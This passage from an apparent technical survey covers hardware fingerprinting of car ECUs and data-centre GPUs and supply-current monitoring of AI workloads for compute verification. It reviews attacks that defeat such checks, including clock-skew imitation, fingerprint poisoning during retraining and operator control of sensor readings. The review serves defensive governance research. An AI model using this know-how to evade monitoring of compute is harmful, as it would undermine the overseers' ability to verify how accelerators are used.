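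Cho and Shin measured the false-positive rate of 0.055% on 30 minutes of traffic from the Honda, about 2.25 million messages, which they also used to construct 300 examples of each of four kinds of attack. At that rate, CIDS detected every example of the hardest kind, a masquerade with no irregular interval at the changeover. The rate may still be too high for a car. If the rate is per batch of 20 messages and the system watches all the traffic, half an hour of driving would produce about 60 false alarms. Adding the correlation test eliminated the false positives in this dataset, but half an hour in one car is a small sample on which to base a general conclusion.

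When messages are sent at irregular intervals, CIDS can detect that something is wrong but cannot trace the sender, because it needs a regular interval to estimate clock skew.

Cho and Shin considered it an advantage that their method did not need time stamps, which an attacker could fake. However, software also controls when an ECU sends a message. *Shape of the Cloak* (Ying, Sagong and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who fully controlled one ECU and could silence another could imitate the silenced ECU's skew by adjusting when it sent its own messages. The imitation succeeded in every hardware trial, on a prototype bus and in a real car. It worked against both CIDS and a revised version that computes offsets according to the standard definition, even though the revised version was better at detecting ordinary masquerades. The attacker did not have to alter the quartz crystal, because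 the receiver measures only arrival times.

### Voltage

An ECU sends a 0 by driving one wire of the bus, CAN-High, to about 3.5 volts and the other, CAN-Low, to about 1.5 volts. For a 1, both wires rest near 2.5 volts. Receivers respond only to the difference between the wires, so the standard can allow each wire a wide voltage range during a 0, from 2.75 to 4.5 volts for CAN-High and from 0.5 to 2.25 volts for CAN-Low.

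The component that drives the wires is the transceiver. While it sends a 0, its two main transistors behave like small resistors, and manufacturing variation gives them slightly different resistances. Cho and Shin (2017), in *Viden*, write the resulting voltages as

V_H = V_CC − V_D − I × R_P

V_L = V_G + V_D + I × R_N

where V_CC is the supply voltage, V_G the ground voltage, V_D the drop across a diode, I the current, and R_P and R_N the resistances of the two transistors. The current is (V_CC − V_G − 2V_D) divided by the total resistance of the transistors and the bus.

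Suppose the supply is 5 volts, the ground is 0, each diode drops 0.7 volts and the bus has a resistance of 60 ohms. Two transistors of 24 ohms each then put 3.5 volts on one wire and 1.5 on the other. If the upper transistor in another unit has 25 ohms, the voltages are about 3.474 and 1.493, which are 26 and 7 millivolts lower. Both units send a valid 0, but a sensor can tell them apart by the difference in voltage.

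Supply and ground voltages also vary between ECUs, because each ECU has its own voltage regulator. The fingerprint therefore depends on both the transceiver and its power supply, much as the magnetic fingerprint of a laptop processor depended on the circuits around it.

Once another system has detected an attack, Viden looks for the ECU that sent it. It samples the voltage on the two wires during a message and discards the readings taken when all the other ECUs acknowledge receipt at once, since those don't help identify the sender. From the rest it calculates the most common voltage and two percentiles for each wire. It then adds up the deviations of these six figures from the ideal voltage, which is 3.5 volts for one wire and 1.5 for the other. A passing change in an ECU's temperature pushes the two wires' voltages in opposite directions, so its effects largely cancel in the sum. The running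 total of these sums grows along a nearly straight line, and its slope is the ECU's fingerprint. Viden corrects the slope with each new set of readings. If two ECUs have nearly the same slope, a machine-learning classifier compares the six figures directly.

Viden worked with 50,000 voltage samples a second, whereas an earlier voltage method needed 2.5 billion. Cho and Shin report a false identification rate of 0.2% from tests on a bench prototype and two cars. They also simulated attackers who tried to match another ECU's voltage. In these simulations, the highest misidentification rate for any ECU was 0.7% with the Honda's six ECUs and 3.2% after they added five from a Chevrolet. As with radios, errors increased with the number of candidates, even though there were only 11 here.

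Voltage looked safer than clock skew because software does not set it. Sagong, Poovendran and Bushnell (2019), in *Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Voltage-based Intrusion Detection Systems in Controller Area Networks*, argue that voltage is the more reliable fingerprint because the transceiver's hardware determines it. They also warn that the extra wires for measuring voltage give an attacker who compromises the measuring ECU a new way to interfere with the bus. Viden relies on a weaker assumption, that an attacker can shift the voltage roughly by draining the battery or changing the ECU's temperature, but cannot control it precisely from moment to moment and has no physical access to the car.

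In *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting*, Ahmed, Juliato and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker with hardware on the bus that can output a chosen voltage, such as a tampered transceiver or a device in the diagnostic port. They point out that the permitted range on CAN-High is only 1.75 volts wide, so at a resolution of 5 millivolts it contains just 350 levels, which is very few for a fingerprint that has to resist guessing.

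Their method, which they first presented in 2019, measures each message at two points near opposite ends of the bus and uses the ratio of the two voltages. In a simplified circuit with the same resistance R beyond each measuring point, the ratio is

V_a / V_b = (R_b + R) / (R_a + R)

where R_a and R_b are the resistances of the wire between the sender and the two points. The sender's own voltage has dropped out. Take an ECU with 0.5 ohms of wire on one side and 1.5 on the other, and let R be 60 ohms. If the ECU sends at 2.0 volts, the sensors read about 1.983 and 1.951. If it sends at 2.1 volts, they read 2.083 and 2.049. The ratio is 1.017 both times, whereas an ECU halfway along the wire would have a ratio of 1.

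On a test bench with ten identical boards, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.998 and was 0.994 for the worst board. In a real car, parked and driving, scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.994. Ahmed and colleagues tried voltage imitation only on the bench, where one board matched the voltage of each of three others and sent about 600 messages against each. The system identified the attacking board every time.

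The ratio has this resistance because it measures the sender's position on the wire. By the same formula, a different ECU in the same place would have the same ratio. That is acceptable in a car, where the concern is an attacker elsewhere on the bus, but a comparable measurement of accelerators would show the verifier which socket responded, not which chip was in it.

### Drift

All these methods compare a new reading with an old one, and an ECU's voltage changes in between. Cho and Shin recorded two ECUs in the Honda, then recorded them again eight days later, after the car had been driven 700 miles. Both fingerprints had shifted by the same amount, most probably because the state of the battery had changed. Viden can correct a shift that all ECUs share by estimating the change in supply voltage and adjusting every record accordingly.

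Other changes affect one ECU but not its neighbours. In the undated preprint *Efficient Voltage-based Intrusion Detection for in-Vehicle Networks*, Iosif, Popa and Groza measured such changes with the ECUPrint dataset, which covers 57 ECUs in nine cars and a tractor. They describe it as the largest of its kind. For two of the cars, it also includes recordings made after the engine had been running for up to an hour.

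The method reduces each voltage recording to 16 numbers and stores one average per ECU, which takes about 128 bytes. It assigns a new reading to the ECU with the nearest average. The researchers built the records from 20 readings per ECU with the engine just started, then tested them on readings from a warm car. They repeated the test after updating each record to

(n_cold × C_cold + n_warm × C_warm) / (n_cold + n_warm)

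where C_cold and C_warm are the averages of the cold and warm readings and n is the number of readings in each. With 20 of each, the record moves exactly halfway to the new average. The table gives the true-accept rates, the share of an ECU's readings that the system recognised, for the ECUs that changed most.

| ECU | Condition | Without update | With update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Civic, ECU 3 | 30 minutes of driving | 76.38% | 100% |
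| Honda Civic, ECU 3 | 60 minutes of driving | 1.00% | 100% |
| Ford Fiesta, ECU 7 | 60 minutes with engine running | 91.62% | 100% |
| Ford Fiesta, ECU 2 | 60 minutes with engine running | 97.76% | 99.93% |

The other ten ECUs in the two cars stayed above 99% after an hour even without an update, so an average over all 13 would have hidden an almost total failure in one of them. With updates, every ECU had a true-accept rate of at least 99.93% and a false-accept rate of at most 0.03% after the same hour.

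Even 0.03% mattered for one ECU in the Fiesta. Its precision after the update was 96.49%, so about one in 28 of the readings that the system attributed to it came from other ECUs. Those ECUs supplied far more readings, so misattributing a tiny fraction of them was enough to lower its precision. A verifier would have the same problem with an accelerator that it rarely measures if the register contains many others.

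The sensor's timing also matters. When Iosif and colleagues kept only every sixteenth sample and started sampling at a random moment, the true-accept rate of one ECU fell to about 80%. When they always started at the rising edge of a bit, they could discard 63 of every 64 samples with almost no loss. A verifier with a cheap sensor would do better to focus on aligning its readings than on sampling faster.

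In these experiments the researchers knew which ECU had produced each reading. *Constraint-Guided Clustering for Identifying in-Vehicle Electronic Control Units from Voltage Data*, by Groza, Iosif and Popa, notes that published results on voltage generally depend on such labels and on restricted datasets, and that sorting readings without labels becomes harder with more ECUs. In ECUPrint, an automatic grouping method with its initial settings found 841 groups of readings in the tractor, which has three ECUs. Iosif and colleagues eventually got good agreement for nearly all the vehicles, but they adjusted the settings by hand after comparing the first results with the known answer. Someone trying to count devices from their signals without enrolment would have no such answer to compare with.

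### Retraining as the way in

Updating a fingerprint requires readings already known to come from the right ECU. After an hour of driving, the old record of the Civic's ECU 3 matched 1% of its readings, so it could not have been used to confirm the source of the new ones. Frequent small updates reduce the mismatch between the record and new readings. Relying on the identifier in each message instead would be circular, because the fingerprint is supposed to check that identifier.

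In 2021, Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues showed that two compromised electronic control units (ECUs) can defeat voltage fingerprinting by working together. They accepted that one compromised ECU cannot deliberately change its own fingerprint. But the sensor reads the voltage of a shared wire, so two ECUs together can corrupt what it records. Their attack first distorts the stored fingerprint of a genuine ECU while the system is retraining, then impersonates that ECU by matching the distorted fingerprint. It succeeded at least 90% of the time against two leading systems, in tests that included three CAN buses in two real cars.

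Bhatia and colleagues argue that the attack works whatever voltage features or classifier a system uses. This is plausible, since a better classifier trained on a false record would learn that record more accurately. The attack also exposes a risk in continuous updating, which Cho and Shin had presented as a protection against attackers who exploit outdated fingerprints. Frequent updates prevent that exploit but give an attacker a chance to corrupt the new fingerprints. *CAN-LOC*, by Levy, Shabtai and colleagues, describes the same vulnerability, in which a malicious device on the bus poisons a detection system as the system adapts to its environment.

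Bhatia and colleagues propose a defence called RAID. During retraining, each ECU changes its message format within the limits of the protocol, so that each has its own "dialect". They report that this keeps stored fingerprints from being corrupted and lets voltage systems detect masquerades again, including their own attack.

Iosif and colleagues, whose updating method is open to the same attack, compare RAID with two other defences but do not test it. They cite a 13% increase in bus traffic and added delays of 50 microseconds for RAID. It also needs a random-number generator in every ECU, all starting from the same seed, and they note that distributing this seed amounts to managing cryptographic keys. The second defence, authenticating the retraining messages cryptographically, also requires keys. The third rejects any new reading that is too far from the existing record, much as CIDS does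 with its errors. It needs no secret, but it cannot stop changes small enough to stay within the limit, and Iosif and colleagues leave testing suitable limits to future work.

### Control over the reading and the record

For any fingerprint, a verifier should ask whether the adversary controls the quantity that the sensor reads, even if the underlying flaw is hard to change. Ying and colleagues altered the arrival times without changing the crystal, and Bhatia and colleagues altered the voltage on the wire without changing the transceiver.

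The operator of a data centre has much more control than the attackers in these studies. Viden relies on the reasonable assumption that a remote attacker cannot touch a car's resistors or regulate its power supply precisely. A data centre operator can do both, and also chooses the software that runs on the chips. A timing fingerprint that reaches the verifier through that software has the same weakness as clock skew, and a voltage fingerprint needs a better defence than the argument that software cannot set the voltage. The vehicle experiments cannot show how closely an operator could use this control to match a particular chip.

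The verifier also has to protect the fingerprint record while it is in use, because enrolment at the factory secures only the first version. If an accelerator's fingerprint drifts as much as that of ECU 3 in the Civic, the verifier will have to update the record, and a false update would do as much damage as a false enrolment. Methods that infer a GPU's work from its supply current are vulnerable to corrupted reference recordings in the same way.

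A chip's attestation key could confirm which chip is supplying the reading used to update its fingerprint. However, an operator who had extracted the key could then corrupt the fingerprint too. That would remove the main reason for having both checks, which is that they fail independently. An inspector could take the reading in person instead, but then the fingerprint would have to stay recognisable between visits.

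## Telling apart individual GPUs of the same model

A GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit working in parallel, which gives a verifier far more to compare than one oscillator or transceiver. NVIDIA calls these units streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The L40, a data-centre GPU, has 142 SMs, and the H200 has 132. A program can rank the SMs on one chip by speed, and the ranking stays the same if the whole chip slows down evenly.

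### Where the differences come from

In *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations*, Li, Fu and Luo (2015) divide manufacturing variation into a random part and a systematic part. The random part comes from impurities in the silicon, which vary from one transistor to the next. The systematic part comes from flaws in the lenses that project the circuit pattern onto the chip, which tend to cause similar errors in neighbouring transistors. Both affect a transistor's channel length and the voltage at which it switches on, and therefore its speed. In preliminary experiments, the fastest of a GPU's small arithmetic cores could run at up to 2.2 times the frequency of the slowest.

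Their design would turn these speeds into a PUF by adding a timing circuit to the cores. It picks 128 of a GPU's 2,880 cores and gets two bits from each, for a total of 256. The two bits depend on which of four brackets the core's frequency falls into, with boundaries at

μ − 0.674σ, μ, and μ + 0.674σ

where μ is the intended frequency and σ the standard deviation. If frequencies follow a bell curve, each bracket holds a quarter of the cores. With μ at 3 GHz and σ at 0.1 GHz, the boundaries are about 2.933, 3.000 and 3.067 GHz, and a core running at 2.95 GHz gives the bits 01. If wear slows that core to 2.93 GHz, it gives 00 instead. Li and colleagues list this kind of ageing as an unsolved problem. They identified no actual GPUs, and their design can't help with chips that lack the extra circuits. *G-PUF*, a proposal from 2020, is based on a GPU's error signatures instead.

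Chips of one model can also differ in which units work. The silicon of an L40 has 144 SMs, of which NVIDIA enables 142. Manufacturers commonly switch off faulty units so that they can still sell a chip with a small defect. If any two SMs can be the disabled ones, there are

144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

possible patterns. Such a pattern should not drift with temperature or age, but there are too few patterns to give every chip its own. Among 10,000 L40s, if all patterns were equally likely, each chip would share its pattern with about one other on average.

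### Timing a GPU through a web page

The largest published experiment on GPU fingerprints came from research on online privacy. *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022; extended in a 2026 journal version) tested whether a website could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. Its program uses WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, to make the GPU draw several points at once. One point requires a slow calculation and the others almost no work, so the total drawing time depends mostly on the unit within the GPU that handles the slow point. The program repeats this with different slow points, and the resulting list of times is the fingerprint.

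They first tested nine sets of identical devices, 88 in all. For each set, the table shows the best result from up to three ways of timing the drawing.

| GPU | Devices | Best accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 93.0% | 10.0% |
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Intel UHD Graphics 630 | 15 | 55.5% | 6.7% |
| NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10.0% |
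| Apple M1 | 4 | 73.1% | 25.0% |
| Mali-G71 (Samsung phones) | 6 | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| Mali-G72 (Samsung phones) | 6 | 54.3% | 16.7% |
| Mali-G76 (Samsung phones) | 8 | 54.1% | 12.5% |
| Mali-G77 (Samsung phones) | 6 | 92.7% | 16.7% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the timing method. For the ten oldest Intel computers, one method gave 93.0% and another 36.3%. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound because they tuned the method to each set of computers.

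They also swapped the processors of two of these computers, and the classifier's labels moved with the processors, which contain the GPUs. This result is more encouraging for fingerprinting accelerators than the laptop experiment in which the magnetic signal changed with the surrounding circuits, but the swap involved only two machines.

For the crowd-sourced test, volunteers installed a browser extension that took a fingerprint every four hours. The program used ten points and tried every combination of slow and fast points, taking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 measurements in a median of 1.6 seconds. Over seven months of 2021, the researchers collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices. When they put a random 80% of the fingerprints on record and tested the rest, the closest record belonged to the right device 23% to 29% of the time, depending on the part of the dataset.

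Accuracy was much lower when the researchers enrolled each device from its earliest readings and tested it on later ones, as a verifier would have to do. It was 5.4% with one enrolment session per device and 9.2% with ten, against 0.05% for a random guess. That is still useful to an advertiser, because combining the fingerprint with other information about the browser raised the median time the researchers could track a device from 17.5 to 28 days. But the accuracy is far too low for checking accelerators. The dataset also had 1,605 different GPU configurations, so some of the correct matches only required recognising the type of GPU.

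The journal version adds a test of whether a fingerprint matches the GPU type the browser reports. With a threshold that caught 99% of false reports, the system accepted only 19.4% of honest ones. At 99.9%, it accepted 9.0%. A website can tolerate this because it can ask rejected users for a second login step. An inspector checking 10,000 honest chips at the 99% threshold would have about 8,000 unexplained failures.

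The fingerprints were only partly stable over time. The average similarity between a device's first fingerprint and its later ones stayed well above the similarity between different devices for more than 130 days. But when the researchers trained a classifier on the ten oldest Intel computers and tested it after a restart, it was only 50.3% accurate. Some computers kept their fingerprints, while others changed significantly. Accuracy also depended on the browser version: a classifier trained on Chrome 80 was about 90% accurate on that version but about 60% accurate on Chrome 81. Training on both versions restored accuracy to about 90%.

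Laboratory temperatures and loads are also milder than those in a data centre. Laor and colleagues found that temperature had no effect between 26.4°C and 37°C, but they did not control for voltage. They also did not establish what physically causes the differences. WebGL experts suggested that the units might differ in power consumption or in how they respond to heat, but testing this would require details that only the manufacturers have.

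A verifier of accelerators could at least measure time more precisely than a browser can. Browsers deliberately add random noise to their clocks, up to 100 microseconds in Chrome. In simulations with the 23 Intel computers, raising the maximum noise to 300 microseconds cut accuracy from 63.5% to 37.6%. A program that runs directly on the GPU can count clock cycles without this noise.

### A race for a shared counter

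Researchers can also fingerprint a GPU without using a clock. A program makes many threads (small sequences of instructions that run at the same time) compete for the same place in memory and records the order in which they reach it. Laor and colleagues built a prototype that did this and identified the ten oldest Intel computers with 98% accuracy. It took 150 milliseconds, compared with about 8 seconds for their drawing method.

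Laor and Oren (2025), in *LockedApart*, tested a race-based fingerprinting method on six identical computers with GTX 1650 GPUs and on four identical Samsung phones. On the computers, using Chrome, the method was 16 times faster than the drawing method and 1.5 times as accurate. They describe the results as preliminary and leave the effect of time for later work.

If the race was 1.5 times as accurate in their comparison, the drawing method was at most 67% accurate on these six machines, yet it had earlier reached 95.8% on ten machines with the same processor and GPU models. Browser versions had changed a great deal in between, which may partly explain the difference.

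Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, used a shared counter to re-identify devices from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy. They analyzed more than two million fingerprints and report that accuracy remained stable under various device conditions.

Tee and Happel adapted this counter method to the H200, so their work is the most direct evidence about data-centre accelerators. After a warm-up, one thread in each SM waits briefly, then reads the counter and adds one to it in a single step. No two threads can read the same value, so the number shows the order in which each thread reached the counter. The program repeats this over many rounds and synchronises all the SMs at regular intervals. The fingerprint is the full list of numbers read by every SM.

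Suppose that three SMs, A, B and C, race once. On one GPU they read 0, 1 and 2, and on another they read 1, 0 and 2. The distance between these fingerprints is

|0 − 1| + |1 − 0| + |2 − 2| = 2.

Over many rounds, small but consistent differences in speed add up to a large distance, while chance swaps between evenly matched SMs add noise.

The verifier's challenge number, called the seed, starts a random-number generator that chooses anew each round which thread races in each SM and how long it waits. When Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on 8 GPUs, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly further apart than repeated readings with the same seed.

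The main experiment used 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. Every GPU ran two seeds ten times each, giving 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. Eight of each set of ten runs served as enrolment records and the other two as test readings, and the results combine all possible splits.

| Readings per check | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two, keeping the closer match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

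With one reading, the interval runs from one error in 200 checks to one in 37. Two readings gave a perfect score, but that is still compatible with one error in 67 checks. The method picks the enrolled fingerprint at the smallest distance, so it needs no machine learning. This makes it easier to trust than a neural network that might have learned something irrelevant.

However, these intervals apply to only 24 GPUs, which form 276 pairs that the method might confuse. The 10,000 GPUs in the imaginary cluster Alder form almost 50 million pairs, and the most similar of these would be much more alike than any in the experiment. Tee and Happel expect that more GPUs will require more readings at both enrolment and verification. They also found that fingerprints from one GPU occasionally varied a lot between runs, which is why the second reading helped.

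The researchers did not test the effects of ageing, temperature, transport or switching the power off and on. The paper also does not give the time between enrolment and test runs, so the reported accuracy may apply only to readings taken close together. The restart result from *DrawnApart* makes the lack of restart tests the most urgent gap, since accelerators in a data centre will restart many times between a factory enrolment and an inspection. The researchers suggest recording each chip under a range of conditions, or modelling the changes and correcting for them.

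The researchers developed the program by trial and error, because NVIDIA does not publish how its chips work in enough detail to predict which races will differ. The paper doesn't state whether they used the same 24 GPUs for this tuning. If they did, the program's accuracy could be somewhat lower on other GPUs.

Enrolment takes time because the verifier needs records for every seed it will later use, and eight runs per seed take about 23 seconds. Checking a chip every week for five years with a new seed each time would require 260 seeds, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes of measurement on each chip before sale. That seems practical, though repeating the measurements at several temperatures would multiply the time. This experiment does not address whether another device could produce the right answer in time.

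### Mapping distances on the chip

The time an SM needs to fetch data depends partly on the SM's location. A GPU's shared cache, a fast memory close to the SMs, consists of many slices spread across the chip, and a signal takes longer to reach a distant slice. A program can measure the delay from every SM to a set of memory locations and use the resulting map as a fingerprint. The program tests one SM at a time so that the SMs don't slow each other down.

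Alpay and Alpay measured such a map once a minute for six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, running at full load and about 62°C. The typical variation in an SM's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The correlation between the first map and later ones never fell below 0.9997, where 1 is a perfect match. The map was very stable, but the test covered only one GPU and did not include a restart.

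In a further test, a classifier used only the shape of each SM's delays to distinguish an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. These are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs respectively, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the result does not show that two units of the same model can be told apart, and they leave that question to other work.

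Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, provide the missing comparison on a very small scale. They found that the delay on an L40 ranged from 222.5 to 339.2 cycles, and that a simple sum predicted most of this variation:

L(s, m) = μ + a(s) + b(m)

Here L is the delay between SM s and cache slice m, μ is the chip-wide average, a(s) is the SM's deviation from that average, and b(m) is the slice's. If the average is 277.5 cycles, an SM that is 20 cycles slower than average reading a slice that is 10 cycles faster should take 287.5 cycles. This formula accounts for 87% of the variation, and adding one term raises that to 98%.

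They then measured a second L40. The two GPUs had almost the same average delay, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, so the average could not identify them, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63. After the researchers removed the difference in averages, the delays of corresponding SMs typically differed by about 12 cycles, roughly 2,000 times the noise of 0.006 cycles in repeated measurements. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time.

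So at least two data-centre GPUs of one model have clearly different maps, but the cause is less clear. Alpay and Başaran think that process variation and the pattern of disabled SMs both contribute, but they did not separate the two. If two L40s have different SMs disabled, their remaining SMs could be numbered differently, so the maps would not line up even if the transistors were equally fast. If most of the difference came from this numbering, many L40s in a large register would look alike. The GPUs also ran different driver versions, and the comparison did not rule this out as a cause.

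The researchers held the first L40 at full load for an hour, at 63°C, and took a map every minute. No SM's average delay drifted by more than 0.08 cycles, but the finer details were less steady. A model that located an SM within the chip from 32 delays was 99.2% accurate when trained and tested on an idle GPU, but 8.5% accurate when trained on an idle GPU and tested on a busy one. Retraining it on readings from the busy GPU restored its accuracy to 91.4%. The model located SMs within one chip rather than identifying the chip, but the result shows that a verifier should take readings under the same load as at enrolment or rely on averages.

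The evidence on H200s covers more units, but the evidence on L40s is more informative about stability under load. None of these studies followed dozens of identical data-centre GPUs for months.

### Signatures that identify only the model

The rounding differences that form a class signature arise because computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

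A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and the software library. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* attributes the numerical differences between GPU models to this order, to the library's choice of routine, and to whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturing variation normally doesn't affect any of these, because a slightly slower transistor still produces the right bit as long as it switches before the next clock tick. Two healthy GPUs of the same model therefore make the same rounding errors when they perform the same operations in the same order. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025) also belongs with class signatures, not device fingerprints.

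A class signature may not even single out one model. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists "clock fingerprints" for a range of GPUs and software versions. With one set of software versions, the RTX 3080, RTX 3090 Ti, RTX 4090, A40 and RTX A6000 all had the same fingerprint. With an older set, the RTX 4090 shared a different fingerprint with the RTX 4080 and the L40S. The H100 NVL's fingerprint also changed with the software. A verifier who did not fix the software version could mistake an update for a change of hardware.

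The layout of a GPU's memory is another class signature, and researchers measure it in much the same way as the map of delays. Alpay and Alpay found no division in the memory of a V100, an older data-centre GPU. An H200 had two groups of 66 SMs, each closer to its own half of the memory, and crossing to the other half took 31 extra cycles. A B200 is two chips joined together, and its SMs split into two groups of 74, with crossing taking 30 extra cycles. *DGNA* (2026) also found that A100s and H100s differ in how their SMs are distributed between the two parts of the memory, and linked this to how each design deals with manufacturing defects.

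The verifier measures these layouts directly, so doesn't have to accept the model name the driver reports. But Alpay and Alpay measured only one rented unit of each model, so someone would still have to measure many units to learn how much the layout varies within a model, especially if defects affect it.

Class signatures also make accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a test includes several GPU models, a classifier can get many answers right by recognising the model and guessing among its units. In a test of 100 GPUs, ten each of ten models, a classifier that recognised the model perfectly but could not tell its units apart would be 10% accurate, ten times better than guessing among all 100. The tests on identical devices avoid this problem, so they are more informative for a cluster of identical accelerators than larger tests on mixed hardware.

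### The missing electrical measurements

No published study appears to have identified individual data-centre accelerators of one model from their current, voltage or electromagnetic emissions. The best results so far come from timing measurements made in software.

The closest electrical evidence comes from CPUs. *The Finger in the Power* covers 291 desktops and servers in six sets of identical machines. A program ran 455 different instructions in about 7 seconds and read the energy each used from a counter built into the processor. A classifier using statistics such as the average and spread of these readings identified the right machine 91% of the time among 7 AMD servers, 76% among 17 desktops and 55% among 123 Intel servers. A random guess among those 123 would be right 0.8% of the time.

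Nearly all of the 20 instructions that contributed most to the classification were vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and use more power than most others. Accelerators spend most of their time on similar arithmetic, so they might also have a strong electrical signature, but this is a guess that has yet to be tested.

Giving the classifier the processor's temperature raised its accuracy on the 123 Intel servers from 26% to 55%. The temperature reading came from the machine being tested, as it did with the Bluetooth devices that reported their own temperature.

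The fingerprints also became less reliable within days. Even with the temperature correction, accuracy for the Intel servers fell from 55% to 30% after eight days and 28% after ten. Accuracy for the desktops was 71% after three days. In a longer test of 16 desktops, without the correction, accuracy was 28.5% after eight months, compared with 6.25% for a random guess. The fingerprints still held some information about the machine after months, but too little to identify it reliably.

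This is difficult partly because power use depends on more than the chip. The researchers mention noise on the power supply and the activity of other computers on the same circuit, and a data centre has plenty of both. They conclude that power readings alone cannot identify one computer in a large population well enough to authenticate it, and recommend combining them with other fingerprints.

Magnetic readings of laptops suggest that a sensor outside the machine might tell GPUs apart better than the processor's own counter. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts through its own power circuits, and a sensor on its supply line would also pick up the memory and other parts of the board. Besides comparing many units of one model, an experiment would therefore have to move boards between servers, replace power components and repeat the readings over months.

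Nobody has measured how far apart two electrical readings of one accelerator are, or how close the readings of two different units can be, so a verifier can't yet set a threshold for an electrical fingerprint. At least some of these measurements exist for the timing methods, but those methods take their readings from a program on the operator's machine.

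## Reading a GPU's work from its supply current

A sensor on a GPU's power cable can pick up a workload signature, which identifies the kind of work but not the chip that did it. For Alder, the signature could help show whether the accelerators spent March training a model or doing something else.

### What a current probe records

The probe in the 2026 experiments is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable without cutting it. Current in a wire creates a magnetic field, and a change in that field induces a voltage in the loop:

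v(t) = M × dI/dt

where I is the current, t the time and M a constant that depends on the coil. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time, which turns it back into a signal proportional to the current. The output is 50 millivolts per amp, so a swing of 10 amps appears as half a volt.

A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe cannot measure a GPU's average power draw. The probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second. Slower changes still appear indirectly, because they alter the size of the fast fluctuations. Software measures that size every 2 milliseconds, and the resulting curve, called the envelope, follows the phases of the work.

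Each training step has three phases: the forward pass computes an output, the backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update makes those changes. Inference has only the forward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) write that the optimizer update makes training stand out most. They expect memory speed, not arithmetic, to limit the GPU during the update, which makes the current quieter than in the other phases. An idle GPU's current shows mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz.

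Inference also has two phases that load the GPU differently. The speed of arithmetic limits prefill, when a language model processes the prompt, while the speed of memory limits decode, when it generates the answer. A monitor built to recognize only one phase may misclassify the other as a forbidden workload.

### Sorting recordings by type of work

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces from one NVIDIA H200, at about ten million samples a second. The traces cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training. They also cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

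Their software reduces each trace to 30 numbers, such as the share of the signal's power in each frequency band. None of them depends on the overall size of the current. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classifies the trace as AI work or not. If the trace is classified as AI work, a second forest labels it as training or inference.

The forests were 97% accurate on language models they had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95% with one sample in 256, so a cheaper sensor would do nearly as well.

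However, a verifier could not act on a single trace. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 3% error rate would mean about 520 mistakes per GPU per day. The inference recordings also covered only prefill, whereas a working chatbot spends much of its time on decode.

### Checking a GPU against its own declaration

A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of training, including training disguised in any way the verifier thinks of. Scher and Thiergart had described an alternative in which the verifier records the permitted work and investigates anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this alternative on 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200.

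Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of the declared work, which was decode, prefill and idling. This method repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random until each one is alone. A window unlike the others separates after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of window scores from separate recordings of decode and idling.

The monitor scores a five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. On a test day not used for fitting, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, which makes those detections weaker evidence, and all 188 episodes used the same disguise.

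The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. Only about 28 minutes were inference, and having no false alarms in that time is compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate would be a burden at scale, because one alarm per GPU every 8.35 hours would come to about 1,200 an hour across 10,000 idle GPUs.

An alarm means only that the GPU did something outside the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Its score was just as high for a training run that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation. This suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything, but it would suit a busy cloud provider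 less well because every customer's workload would have to be in the reference.

### When the reference is wrong

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the forest and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either set is incomplete or corrupt, and distinguished failures the verifier would notice from those it would not.

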